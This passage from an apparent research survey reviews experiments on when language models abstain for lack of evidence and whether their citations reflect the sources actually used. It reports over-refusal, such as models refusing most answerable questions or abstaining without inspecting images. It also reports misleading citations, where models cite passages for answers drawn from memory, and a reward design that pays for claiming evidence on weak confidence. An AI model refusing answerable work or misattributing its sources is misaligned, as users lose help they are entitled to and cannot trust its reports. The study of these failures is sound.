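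Multiple-choice questions need particular attention because the options themselves are evidence. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, agents still answered questions about marker genes by eliminating options after the researchers withdrew the data.

Even items that pass several automatic checks can be faulty. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had four language models introduce defects into answerable questions and kept an item only if all four approved it. An expert then judged a sample and passed 93.3% of the items meant to have missing information when the context was a single document, and 86.7% when it was several. Missing information was also among the hardest defects for the models to create.

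### Why recent experiments seem to disagree

Published abstention rates range from almost zero to 100%. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports 100% for a small Llama model given off-topic passages. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports rates near zero for some of the eight models tested on multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed. But the experiments withheld different things and counted different responses as success.

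| Experiment | What the model received | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasolino | Off-topic passages | Any abstention | 100% |
| Setiawan, missing evidence | On-topic passages without the answer | Any abstention | 99–100% |
| Setiawan, misleading evidence | One altered passage and four without the answer | Any abstention | 26–86% |
| Muhamed and colleagues, single documents | A question or document with one of six kinds of defect | Abstention for the right reason | 73% for the best model |
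| Muhamed and colleagues, several documents | The same kinds of defect, with ten passages | Abstention for the right reason | 47% for the best model |
| Wilcox and colleagues | No passages, and only false options | Choosing "I abstain from answering" | 2–74% |

Fasolino used Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on an ordinary computer, and prompted it to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". When the context was three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. It could have answered most of the questions from memory, since it got 83.7% of them right when told to use its own knowledge and given no passages. With the normal search results it got only 77.6% right, partly because it also abstained when the search missed the answer. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's football team from memory but replied "Not enough information"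 when given the retrieved passages.

This shows that a small model can abstain on questions it could answer from memory, at least when the passages are obviously irrelevant. But the 147 runs covered only 37 different questions, so a true failure rate of several per cent could have gone unnoticed.

Setiawan made the passages harder to dismiss. For the missing-evidence condition, Setiawan used the passages that a search program ranked highest among those without the answer, and for the misleading condition, put a false name, year or number into a passage that had contained the answer. The table shows how often each model answered, first when the instruction did not mention abstention and then when it told the model to abstain if the context was not enough.

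| Model and dataset | Missing, abstention not mentioned | Missing, told to abstain | Misleading, told to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Natural Questions | 26.7% | 1.0% | 43.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 3.0% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 3.0% | 0.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 3.6% | 0.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.3% |
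| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.4% |

The results for missing evidence agree with Fasolino's. The last column, which Setiawan describes as a collapse of abstention, instead measures how models respond to false evidence. The altered passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition because it gives a plausible answer. The models had instructions to answer from the context, and 63% of their answers repeated the false value it contained. They had little reason to doubt that value, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without passages, and none of the other four passages contained the true answer. The column shows that an instruction to abstain does not protect users from false documents, but a model can score badly on it and still reliably recognise when evidence is missing.

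Setiawan also tried comparing each answer with the one the model gave from memory, and having the model abstain if the two clearly disagreed. This cut the average rate of answering misleading questions from 41.6% to 13.3%. But it also made the models abstain on about half of the questions they could answer correctly from good passages, because their answers from memory were too unreliable to check the documents against.

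The low scores in *RefusalBench* come mainly from a stricter test. Muhamed and colleagues used six kinds of defect: missing information, contradiction, ambiguity, a false premise, a request for an opinion, and a mismatch in the level of detail, such as a question about a city's average income when the document gives only two people's salaries. The model had to choose a refusal code that named the defect, and the wrong code counted as a failure.

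Most models could handle missing information, but almost none could handle the mismatches in detail. They also tended to label other defects as "missing information", and this mistake accounted for a quarter of all their responses on single documents. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on single documents, 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several. These are 2025 models, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones, but abstaining and identifying the defect are still worth testing separately. A model that answers the salary question by saying the document lacks the information has abstained correctly and would pass Fasolino's test, but it would fail this one.

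The same experiment shows the drawback of indiscriminate caution. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused over 60% of those it should have answered. The answerable questions all had a slight defect that a careful reader could resolve, so GPT-4o would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary questions.

Wilcox and colleagues wrote 194 questions from research papers about the Arctic and gave the models the questions without the papers, so their test is further from grounded question answering. In one version, the options were the correct answer, three false ones and "I abstain from answering". In the other, a fourth false option replaced the correct one.

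| Model | Abstained with the correct option present | Abstained with it removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
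| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |

Only the two largest differences were statistically significant after correction for testing eight models. Neither version included any evidence, which helps explain the small changes. A model that has never learned the answer cannot tell that it has been removed from the list. In grounded question answering, abstaining would be right in both versions, but Wilcox and colleagues were testing knowledge, so they reasonably count it as an error when the correct option is listed.

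Ignorance does not fully explain the false answers, however. The reported scores imply that ChatGPT 5.6 Terra chose the correct option about 52% of the time when it was available, about twice the rate expected from random choice among the four answers. It must have been able to identify some correct answers or rule out some false ones. Yet when the correct option was removed, it nearly always chose a false one. It may have treated the question as a request for the best available option, which is a natural reading of a multiple-choice test.

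The question format affects how often models abstain, even when they receive the relevant text. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) had models match questions about long passages to a shared pool of answers, then removed two of every five correct answers from the pool. Models gave a false answer to between 17% and 100% of the affected questions. Adding an explicit "none" option lowered that range to between 10% and 56%, but it also made ten of the eleven models abstain more often on questions whose answers remained. Wording outside the question can have an equally large effect. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user's insistence on a claim raised one model's abstention rate by 41 percentage points.

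### Where along a chain a model starts to answer

These experiments compare separate conditions, but evidence often arrives piece by piece. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* turns this into a test with four levels of context for each question:

- C0 is unrelated or only loosely related to the answer.
- C1 concerns the right subject but lacks a necessary fact.
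- C2 is the first level that contains everything needed.
- C3 adds further support or harmless extra text.

For the footbridge, C1 could name the designer and C2 could add her year of birth. The model should abstain at C0 and C1, start answering at C2 and continue at C3. The researchers compute sᵢ, the log-odds between the answer and abstention at level i, and take the first level where sᵢ is positive as the point where the model switches. Flip accuracy is the share of questions for which that level is C2. A model that always answers or always abstains scores zero.

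Their training method, Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training, teaches the correct response at each level and adds a penalty for switching in the wrong place:

L = max(0, s₁ + m) + max(0, m − s₂)

where m is a positive margin. The penalty disappears only when abstaining is ahead by at least m at C1 and answering is ahead by at least m at C2. Other terms discourage the model from abstaining at C0's level of evidence too weakly, from losing confidence at C3 and from abstaining on ordinary answerable questions.

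The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in four ways on the same 2,400 questions. One version learned only from contexts that contained enough information to answer the question. Two used adaptations of earlier methods, one with a special rejection token and the other with a separate judgement of whether the model was sure.

| Training | Abstained at C0 and C1 | Favoured answering at C2 | Flip accuracy | Abstained on ordinary answerable questions | Unsupported answers on separate unanswerable questions |
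|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary training | 93.4% | 83.3% | 80.7% | 23.4% | 9.5% |
| Rejection token | 92.5% | 93.0% | 78.1% | 23.6% | 10.1% |
| Sure or unsure | 90.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 24.7% | 16.3% |
| Sufficient contexts only | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.8% |

The version trained only on sufficient contexts never learned to abstain. The other three abstained about equally often before the evidence was complete, but the sure-or-unsure version was much slower to start answering, which an abstention rate alone would not show.

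The special penalty seems to have added little. Boundary training beat the rejection token by only 2.6 points in flip accuracy, from a single training run, and the rejection-token version was better at continuing to answer when C3 added more text. Most of the gain over ordinary training probably came from including insufficient contexts, which also led the model to abstain on almost a quarter of ordinary answerable questions. The comparison leaves out the original Qwen2.5-3B, so it shows how the training methods differ in where the model switches between answering and abstaining, but not where it switched before training.

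After boundary training, the rate of unsupported answers was still 18.0% on questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 5.6% on HotpotQA and 4.2% on MuSiQue. The researchers attribute the higher rate to passages that mention the right names but lack the fact connecting them, a gap that is harder to notice than a missing subject.

When the evidence answers only some parts of a question, the model should answer those parts and abstain on the rest. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks for insufficient context score one answer per question, so they cannot distinguish a model that does this from one that abstains on the whole question or guesses the missing parts.

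### Results on current models

Much of the evidence above comes from small or older models. *EarthRecord* (2026) compared larger ones on questions about changes in land use, which they answered using tools and satellite images. The correct response to 12 of the questions was "insufficient evidence", and each model attempted these three times, giving 36 runs per model. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of their runs, Kimi K2.5 in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5. With so few questions, small differences among the ten mean little, but the gap between them and Gemini 3 Flash is too large to dismiss.

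Real fact-checking may be harder, because the evidence is naturally incomplete and the system also has to search for it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that in the second AVeriTeC competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with too little evidence or with conflicting evidence. These scores reflect failures to find evidence as well as failures to judge it, so they do not show that the models would do as badly on a fixed set of documents.

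Several of the strongest models in *EarthRecord* abstained even when the evidence was sufficient. On questions that asked them to recognise something in the images, GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 29.7% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 38.8% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 42.9%. They usually abstained after only two or three tool calls, and mostly without opening an image. Terra reported insufficient evidence for 28 of these questions in all three attempts, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered 15 of the 28 correctly every time.

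## How wording, pressure and training change abstention

How often a model abstains depends on the question and the evidence, but also on the instruction, the required answer format, what is already in the conversation, and any further training.

### Instructions and answer formats

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT questions that the accompanying passages did not answer. On SQuAD 2.0, the models abstained on 24% to 30% of these questions under a plain prompt, and on 57% to 65% when the prompt encouraged them to abstain if they could not answer.

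The instruction also made the models abstain on questions they could have answered. On MuSiQue, the published scores imply that false abstentions rose from about 17% to 48% for Llama and from about 6% to 24% for Gemma. In *Dr. No* (2026), a similar instruction for questions about pictures improved results on one benchmark's unanswerable questions but sharply reduced accuracy on its answerable ones.

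A worked example in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), adding one unanswerable example caused 272 new abstentions on answerable questions across 13 models. The answers lost this way were nearly as good as the ones the models kept, with an average F1 score of 0.701 compared with 0.745, and 76% of the lost answers had scored at least 0.5.

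Other prompts suppress abstention. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-chat on 204 HotpotQA questions whose retrieved passages lacked the necessary evidence. The model abstained on 76.0% of them when prompted directly, but on only 1.0% under SuRe, which assumes the passages contain an answer and has the model summarise them in support of candidate answers.

The required format matters too, because a program may recognise only one way of abstaining. On questions about research papers, Qwen3-4B abstained 5.6% of the time when only the exact wording counted, and 42.2% of the time when another model judged the same responses.

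Some prompts also add emotional pressure. In one from *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), the user claims to face prison and a fine if the model makes mistakes. The prompt describes severe consequences for wrong answers and none for needless abstentions, so a high abstention rate under it would be weak evidence that a model had detected missing information.

### Answers already in the conversation

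*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* collected wrong answers that four open models gave without evidence. It then asked each question again with documents and put the model's own wrong answer, c, into the conversation. In one version, the answer appeared as an earlier reply from the assistant, "The answer is c." In another, the user wrote, "I'm certain the answer is c. Please confirm it."

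Gemma-4-31B abstained on about 71% of questions when the documents were "neutral" (on topic, but containing neither the right answer nor the wrong answer c) and the conversation contained no earlier answer. Adding the confident assistant reply lowered that rate by 31.9 percentage points. Of the 383 questions on which Gemma had abstained, it then answered 160 with c and 31 with a different wrong answer. The same reply lowered gpt-oss-120b's abstention rate by only 6.7 points.

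The insisting user, by contrast, raised abstention by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but hardly changed it for Gemma. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B almost never abstained under any wording.

The researchers give a reason to doubt that pressure made gpt-oss more cautious. The user's message also asks for confirmation, so a model that finds no support for c may reply that it cannot confirm it, which the scoring rule counts as an abstention. The speaker and the wording also changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Two further versions would help, one in which the user is certain but asks for nothing, and one in which an unsure user asks for confirmation.

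The user's insistence on a wrong answer also lowered accuracy when the documents contained the right one. gpt-oss's false abstentions rose from 0.4% to 8.3%, and its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. Nemotron's accuracy fell further, from 73.2% to 40.3%, and it gave the user's wrong answer 49.1% of the time instead of abstaining. An evaluator who measured only abstention would detect the problem in gpt-oss but miss Nemotron's larger drop in accuracy.

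### Noticing a gap and acting on it

A model that fails to abstain may not have detected that information was missing, or may have detected this and answered anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these failures in two models that write out their reasoning before answering. The questions lacked necessary information, such as a quantity in a maths problem or a detail of a patient's case. Another model judged whether the written reasoning identified what was missing.

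They compared the original models with three alternatives. One was a prompt that told the model to check for missing information. Another was reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and appropriate abstentions. The last was their own method, Judge-Then-Solve, which trains the model to first write "answerable" or "unanswerable", and to stop and abstain if it writes "unanswerable".

| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | False abstentions on answerable questions |
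|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| With prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% |
| With reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 0.6% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| With prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% |
| With reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1.0% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% |

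The original models detected the gap more than twice as often as they abstained. The prompt alone removed most of this difference with little downside. For Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve raised correct abstentions by only 6.6 points over the prompt, while false abstentions rose by 4.1 points. The tradeoff was much better for DeepSeek, with correct abstentions rising by 35.8 points and false abstentions by 7.2.

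With Judge-Then-Solve, both models abstained almost every time they detected a gap. The format largely guarantees this, because a model that writes "unanswerable" has to stop. Qwen still answered more than a quarter of the defective questions, nearly always because it had not detected the gap, and a stricter rule about what to do after detection would not help in those cases. Qwen's detection rate after reinforcement learning is less certain, because the paper also gives it as 77.8%. Written reasoning is also an imperfect measure of detection, because a model could detect a gap without writing about it.

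### Signals inside the model

Lavi and colleagues looked for such a signal in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. If h is the list of activations at one layer just before the model starts its answer, they computed

v = mean(h | unanswerable) − mean(h | answerable)

The result is a direction, v, that points from typical answerable questions towards typical unanswerable ones. They calculated v at many layers and positions and kept the version that, when added to the activations, most raised the probability that the answer would begin with the first token of "unanswerable". To classify a new question, they measured how far its activations lay along v and compared that value with a threshold.

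Within a single dataset, a trained classifier detected unanswerable questions slightly better than the direction did. On other datasets, the share it detected fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for the direction. Wrong labels account for some of the remaining errors, including 26 in a sample of 100 misclassified questions.

The researchers then changed the activations while the models were answering. Adding a large multiple of v raised abstention to 96.8% on unanswerable questions and 95.2% on answerable ones. Subtracting it lowered the rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction can therefore cause abstention, which a classifier alone could not show. But adding or subtracting v mostly changes how readily the model abstains, and large changes nearly erase the distinction between the two kinds of question. The experiment does not show how much the model relies on this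 direction when its activations are left unchanged.

In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) compared the same kind of direction with asking the model whether a passage was sufficient. Across four datasets, Qwen2.5-7B's replies were right 71.3% of the time. The direction was right 82.5% of the time on the dataset it came from and 80.2% on the others. The model's activations evidently contain information about sufficiency that its replies do not fully reflect. Extra weights trained to make the same judgement were right 91.2% of the time on the training dataset but only about 69% elsewhere.

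These figures slightly overstate how well the direction works because the threshold was the median score. That suits a test in which exactly half the questions are unanswerable, but in ordinary use nobody knows that share in advance.

The full method, YOPO, answers the question and checks whether the evidence is sufficient in one run, without changing the model's weights. A small added network edits the activations to improve the answers. The edit disturbs the signal, so a second network reconstructs the unedited activations, and YOPO measures those along the direction. On SQuAD 2.0 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the chance that the signal correctly ranked a random answerable question against a random unanswerable one fell from 83.6% to 78.2% after the edit, and rose to 81.1% with the reconstruction.

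The experiments covered three model sizes, three ways of editing the activations and four datasets. YOPO gave more correct responses than the original model in 31 of the 36 combinations, counting both right answers and right abstentions. With the small network on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct responses rose from 62.2% to 84.9% on RepLiQA, whose documents are not on the web, but fell from 50.8% to 50.4% on the full version of MuSiQue. Without the sufficiency check, the edited models did far worse, because training only on answerable questions had removed their tendency to abstain.

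An internal signal can also reflect something other than whether the evidence is sufficient. In another test, Luo and colleagues created insufficient evidence by replacing the relevant text with unrelated text. A direction in the model's activations already separated the two versions at a layer they considered too early for a judgement about sufficiency to have formed, so it had probably picked up traces of the replacement.

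### GRACE: rewarding the right source

*Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger models and stronger reasoning models did not consistently handle unanswerable questions better, which supports training abstention directly. GRACE does this with reinforcement learning. If the model judges the passages sufficient, it quotes the supporting sentences and then answers. Otherwise, it warns that the evidence is insufficient, and may still answer from memory.

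Zhao and colleagues count the warning as a refusal even when an answer follows it. That is more lenient than the usual rule for grounded question answering.

For training, they retrieved passages with several search methods and split the questions in half. In one half they made sure the supporting passages were present, and in the other they replaced them with distracting ones, keeping the number of passages the same. The reward has four levels:

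| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong route | 0.5 |
| Memory route when the evidence is insufficient | 1.5 |
| Evidence route when the evidence is sufficient | 1.5 + R |

R measures how closely the quoted sentences and the answer match the reference versions. It gives no extra credit for an answer from memory, so it doesn't reward the model for guessing well.

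The reward does lean towards answering. Suppose the model thinks the evidence is sufficient with probability p. The evidence route earns 0.5 + p(1 + R) on average and the memory route earns 0.5 + (1 − p), so the evidence route pays better whenever

p > 1 / (2 + R)

If the model predicts that R will be 1, claiming to have evidence maximizes its expected reward even when it assigns only a 35% probability to the evidence being sufficient. A developer who worries more about unsupported answers could raise the reward for the memory route.

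The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B that received the same passages. TrustAlign trains a model on preferred and rejected responses. ARENA is a reinforcement-learning method whose reward does not account for missing evidence.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA, right answers with evidence | HotpotQA, refusals without | Research papers, right answers with evidence | Research papers, refusals without |
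|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted directly | 89.5% | 60.8% | 78.8% | 42.2% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 84.1% | 44.1% | 62.3% | 67.3% |
| TrustAlign | 11.5% | 96.6% | 36.8% | 61.0% |
| ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% | 73.5% | 20.7% |
| GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% | 74.3% | 74.9% |

Training the same starting model in different ways produced refusal rates from 39% to 97% on HotpotQA. TrustAlign had the 97% rate, but it answered only 11.5% of the answerable questions correctly. GRACE best balanced refusing with answering correctly, though it improved only modestly over direct prompting on HotpotQA. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the other versions received three worked examples in their prompts and GRACE received none.

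It is unclear how many false abstentions GRACE causes, because the published scores combine them with wrong answers. On the research papers, right answers fell by 4.6 points compared with direct prompting, and some of that drop may come from needless refusals. But on HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing too often to answering too often after training. Its right answers rose from 27.4% to 88.9%, while correct refusals fell from 89.2% to 44.6%.

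### Twin Worlds: checking the answer under new names

Nguyen and colleagues leave the model unchanged and use their renaming test to decide whether to accept its answer. The system answers the original question and three renamed copies with shifted dates, translates the new answers back and computes

s = (number of translated answers that agree with the original) / 3

It gives the original answer if s is at least 0.60, so two of the three copies must agree. Otherwise it abstains.

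One question was what position Gareth Bale played in his final season. The only relevant information in the passage was that he spent much of his career as a winger. The model first answered "winger". It gave the same answer under one invented name, but under the other two it replied that there was no information. The score was 0.33, so the system abstained, which was correct.

Every HotpotQA question in the test came with its supporting passages, and every FaithEval question was unanswerable, so abstaining was always wrong on HotpotQA and always correct on FaithEval.

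| Model | False abstentions, direct prompt | False abstentions, Twin Worlds | Correct abstentions, direct prompt | Correct abstentions, Twin Worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 70.1% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 1.6% | 1.3% | 24.7% | 64.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.5% | 1.7% | 28.8% | 65.6% |

The gain is large, and false abstentions increase very little. The separate sufficiency check did about as well as Twin Worlds on FaithEval with GPT-5.1, but it abstained on 14.3% of the HotpotQA questions.

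Annotators judged whether the evidence was sufficient to answer each of 200 questions from HotpotQA and MIRAGE. Twin Worlds agreed with them on 86% of the questions they considered answerable, which implies that it abstained on about 14%. That is hard to reconcile with false-abstention rates below 2%, so the true false-abstention rate may depend heavily on the choice of questions.

The researchers compared Twin Worlds with the sufficiency check and a method that looks for disagreement among repeated answers. They chose 200 unanswerable questions on which those other two methods favoured answering, which made low abstention rates for both almost inevitable. Twin Worlds abstained 71% of the time, the sufficiency check 11% and the disagreement method 9%.

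With GPT-5.1, invented names distinguished supported from unsupported answers better than other real names did. With invented names, translated answers agreed with the original 80.4% of the time when the passages supported the answer and 21.5% when they did not. With other real names, the figures were 68.7% and 47.5%, probably because the model has memories of those names too. Paraphrasing without renaming barely distinguished the two cases, at 81.1% and 80.0%, so an answer that stays the same under paraphrase is little evidence of whether it came from the passages or from memory.

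The method runs the model four times for each question and took 3.8 seconds on GPT-5.1, compared with 1.6 seconds for a direct answer. It also depends on a program that finds the names, which missed at least one name in 4.3% of questions. It cannot protect users from false documents, because an answer copied from a false passage will still follow the renaming.

### Settings to fix, vary and report

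When comparing models, an evaluator should fix the passages and their order, the worked examples, the sampling settings and the maximum response length, which is easy to overlook. In the conversation experiment, Qwen3.5 abstained in only 2.0% of its responses when it had no evidence, but another 11.0% were failures, mostly because it reached the length limit before answering. Evaluators should count such failures in a separate category.

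A test should vary both the instruction and the conversation. A reasonable minimum is two prompts, one that permits abstention and one that doesn't mention it, each run with and without an earlier wrong answer in the conversation. Each version should include both answerable and unanswerable questions, so that a model can't score well by always abstaining. If the test includes users' claims, some should be true, so that a model can't score well by distrusting all of them.

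The report should give the exact prompts and the rule for counting abstentions. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) and *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) use nearly identical instructions for a judge model, but only the first lists "making assumptions" as a form of abstention. If a model replies, "Assuming the footbridge opened shortly before its repainting, 1986," one judge could count this as an abstention and the other as an unsupported answer. For methods with a threshold, such as Twin Worlds or an internal direction, the report should also state how the researchers chose the threshold and what share of the questions used to set it were unanswerable.

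## Testing whether a cited source was used

A system that answers and abstains correctly can still credit the wrong passage. Wallat and colleagues call a citation of document a for statement s faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The model received a in its input.
2. a supports s.
3. a causally influenced the model to write s.

A program can rule out invented references by checking that the cited document was in the input, and the usual citation checks test whether the document supports the answer. Testing whether the document influenced the answer requires an experiment. Wallat and colleagues derive two testable consequences from their definition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its answer or reach the same answer another way, for example from memory. If someone adds irrelevant material, the citation should stay the same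 as long as the answer does.

Value substitution changes a value in the cited document and checks whether the model's answer changes. An unchanged answer does not prove that the original citation was unfaithful, because a model may use a document and still reject an altered value.

### Planting words from the answer in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant material on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. Their planting test has three steps:

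1. Ask a question with retrieved passages, and record which phrases in the answer carry a citation.
2. Copy one of those phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. Ask again, and check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when that passage was a random document. The rate was 57% for passages the model had classed as relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These figures include only cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer, which were 63% to 70% of the total.

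Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it five passages per question and required exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, which had not mentioned him. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

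They also added a control that the original test lacked. A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so they measured

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The table gives the range across four sets of questions.

| Passage that received the words | Cited with planting | Cited without planting | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
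| Relevant but uncited | 2.9–14.8% | 0% | 2.9 to 14.8 |
| Taken from another question | 2.2–10.8% | 0–0.9% | 2.1 to 10.8 |
| Cited for another sentence, counting any citation | 78.9–89.6% | 100% | −21.1 to −10.4 |
| Cited for another sentence, counting only citations for the same claim | 10.8–19.7% | 0–0.2% | 10.6 to 19.7 |

For relevant but uncited passages, the control is zero by design. Deleting the planted words restores the original input, and the model chooses its words without randomness, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage.

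The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The experimenters selected these passages because the model cited them, so if any citation of the passage counts, the rate without planting is 100%. Planting lowered the rate to 79–90%, which would look like widespread post-rationalization without the control. Counting only citations attached to the same claim removes this problem and leaves an effect of 11 to 20 points.

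This does not explain away the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found, because they also looked for a citation attached to the planted phrase. Their decision to count only answers that repeated the phrase is more questionable. When Khan and Bhuyan planted nothing, the chosen words still appeared in 60% to 74% of answers, so their appearance does not show that planting had any effect. The restriction also raises the rates. If none of the excluded cases counted as a moved citation, the 12% for random documents would be about 9% of all 1,344 cases.

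Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, all trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows how often each model moved its citation to a relevant passage it had not cited before.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
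| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement, which makes sense because the reward did not depend on which passage the model cited. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 points worse than the original model. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so an agent that moved its citations a third less often on Natural Questions could have gone unnoticed.

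The format was also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to search several times before answering but here received five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the rates come from somewhat different sets of answers.

All four models had much lower planting rates on RAGTruth. Its passages come from the web, not Wikipedia, and its answers are longer, but the experiment does not show which difference explains the lower rates. A planting rate measured on one collection of documents is therefore a poor estimate for another.

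### What a moved citation shows

If a citation moves to the altered passage, the model must have chosen that passage partly by matching words, but its answer did not necessarily come from memory. In the Joker example, the model may have read Ledger's name in the passage about him and then cited the wrong passage.

Khan and Bhuyan follow Wallat and colleagues in calling this post-rationalization. They acknowledge a more charitable reading, since the edited episode summary does contain the words and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages. They have not checked by hand how often this reading fits.

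A citation that stays in place is just as ambiguous. A model could recall Ledger from memory and then cite the passage that best matches its answer, usually the one about him. The model would then pass the planting test even though its citation was post-rationalized. The planting rate is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on how often answers come from memory.

Invented facts would help separate the two problems. An experimenter could add "The Orsley footbridge opened" to the passage about the Pell Street library and ask when the bridge opened. No model has learned that date, so if the model gives the right year and cites the library passage, memory cannot be the reason. Comparing the results with those for famous facts would show whether planted words change a model's citations more easily when it already knows the answer. The experimenter should also vary the position of the planted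 words, since Khan and Bhuyan always put them at the end of the passage, and models may favour text in certain positions.

### Citations on answers from memory

Value substitution gives more direct evidence of where an answer came from. Abbas and colleagues replaced dates throughout the passages and also recorded whether each answer included a citation.

| Model | Cited answers among those from memory | Cited answers among those from the passages |
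|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 of 6 (17%) | 58 of 491 (12%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 of 27 (44%) | 206 of 388 (53%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 of 38 (95%) | 392 of 417 (94%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 35 (100%) | 373 of 390 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50 of 56 (89%) | 209 of 224 (93%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 of 70 (94%) | 362 of 371 (98%) |

The four larger models cited passages for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as for answers that followed the passages. A citation is therefore almost no evidence that an answer came from the passages. The two smallest models cited less in both cases because they often didn't use the required format.

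When a model answered from memory, its citation could not be correct, because the edit had removed the original date from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the answer's date in 0 of 35 such cases, compared with 96.5% of the cited answers that followed the passages. A citation checker should have been able to tell these two groups apart easily.

Abbas and colleagues found that entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another, did no better than chance at detecting which answers came from memory rather than the passages. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random answer from memory as more suspicious than a random answer from the passages, so 0.5 is chance. One model, given only the passage that Qwen2.5-7B had cited, scored 0.532 (95% interval 0.415 to 0.646). On average it rated the answers from memory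 as better supported than the others. Three more entailment models did no better when they compared answers with all the passages.

Abbas and colleagues attribute this to how models choose citations. A model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so a check for support cannot show that the passage went unused. This explains ordinary use well, because documents and memory usually agree, but it cannot explain the experiment, where no passage agreed with the remembered date. There, the entailment models failed to detect that the cited passage contradicted the answer. Searching the cited passage for the date would have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

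### Detecting answers from memory

Abbas and colleagues also compared ten methods of telling the two kinds of answer apart. The table groups most of them by what they measure.

| What the method measures | Mean AUROC across the six models |
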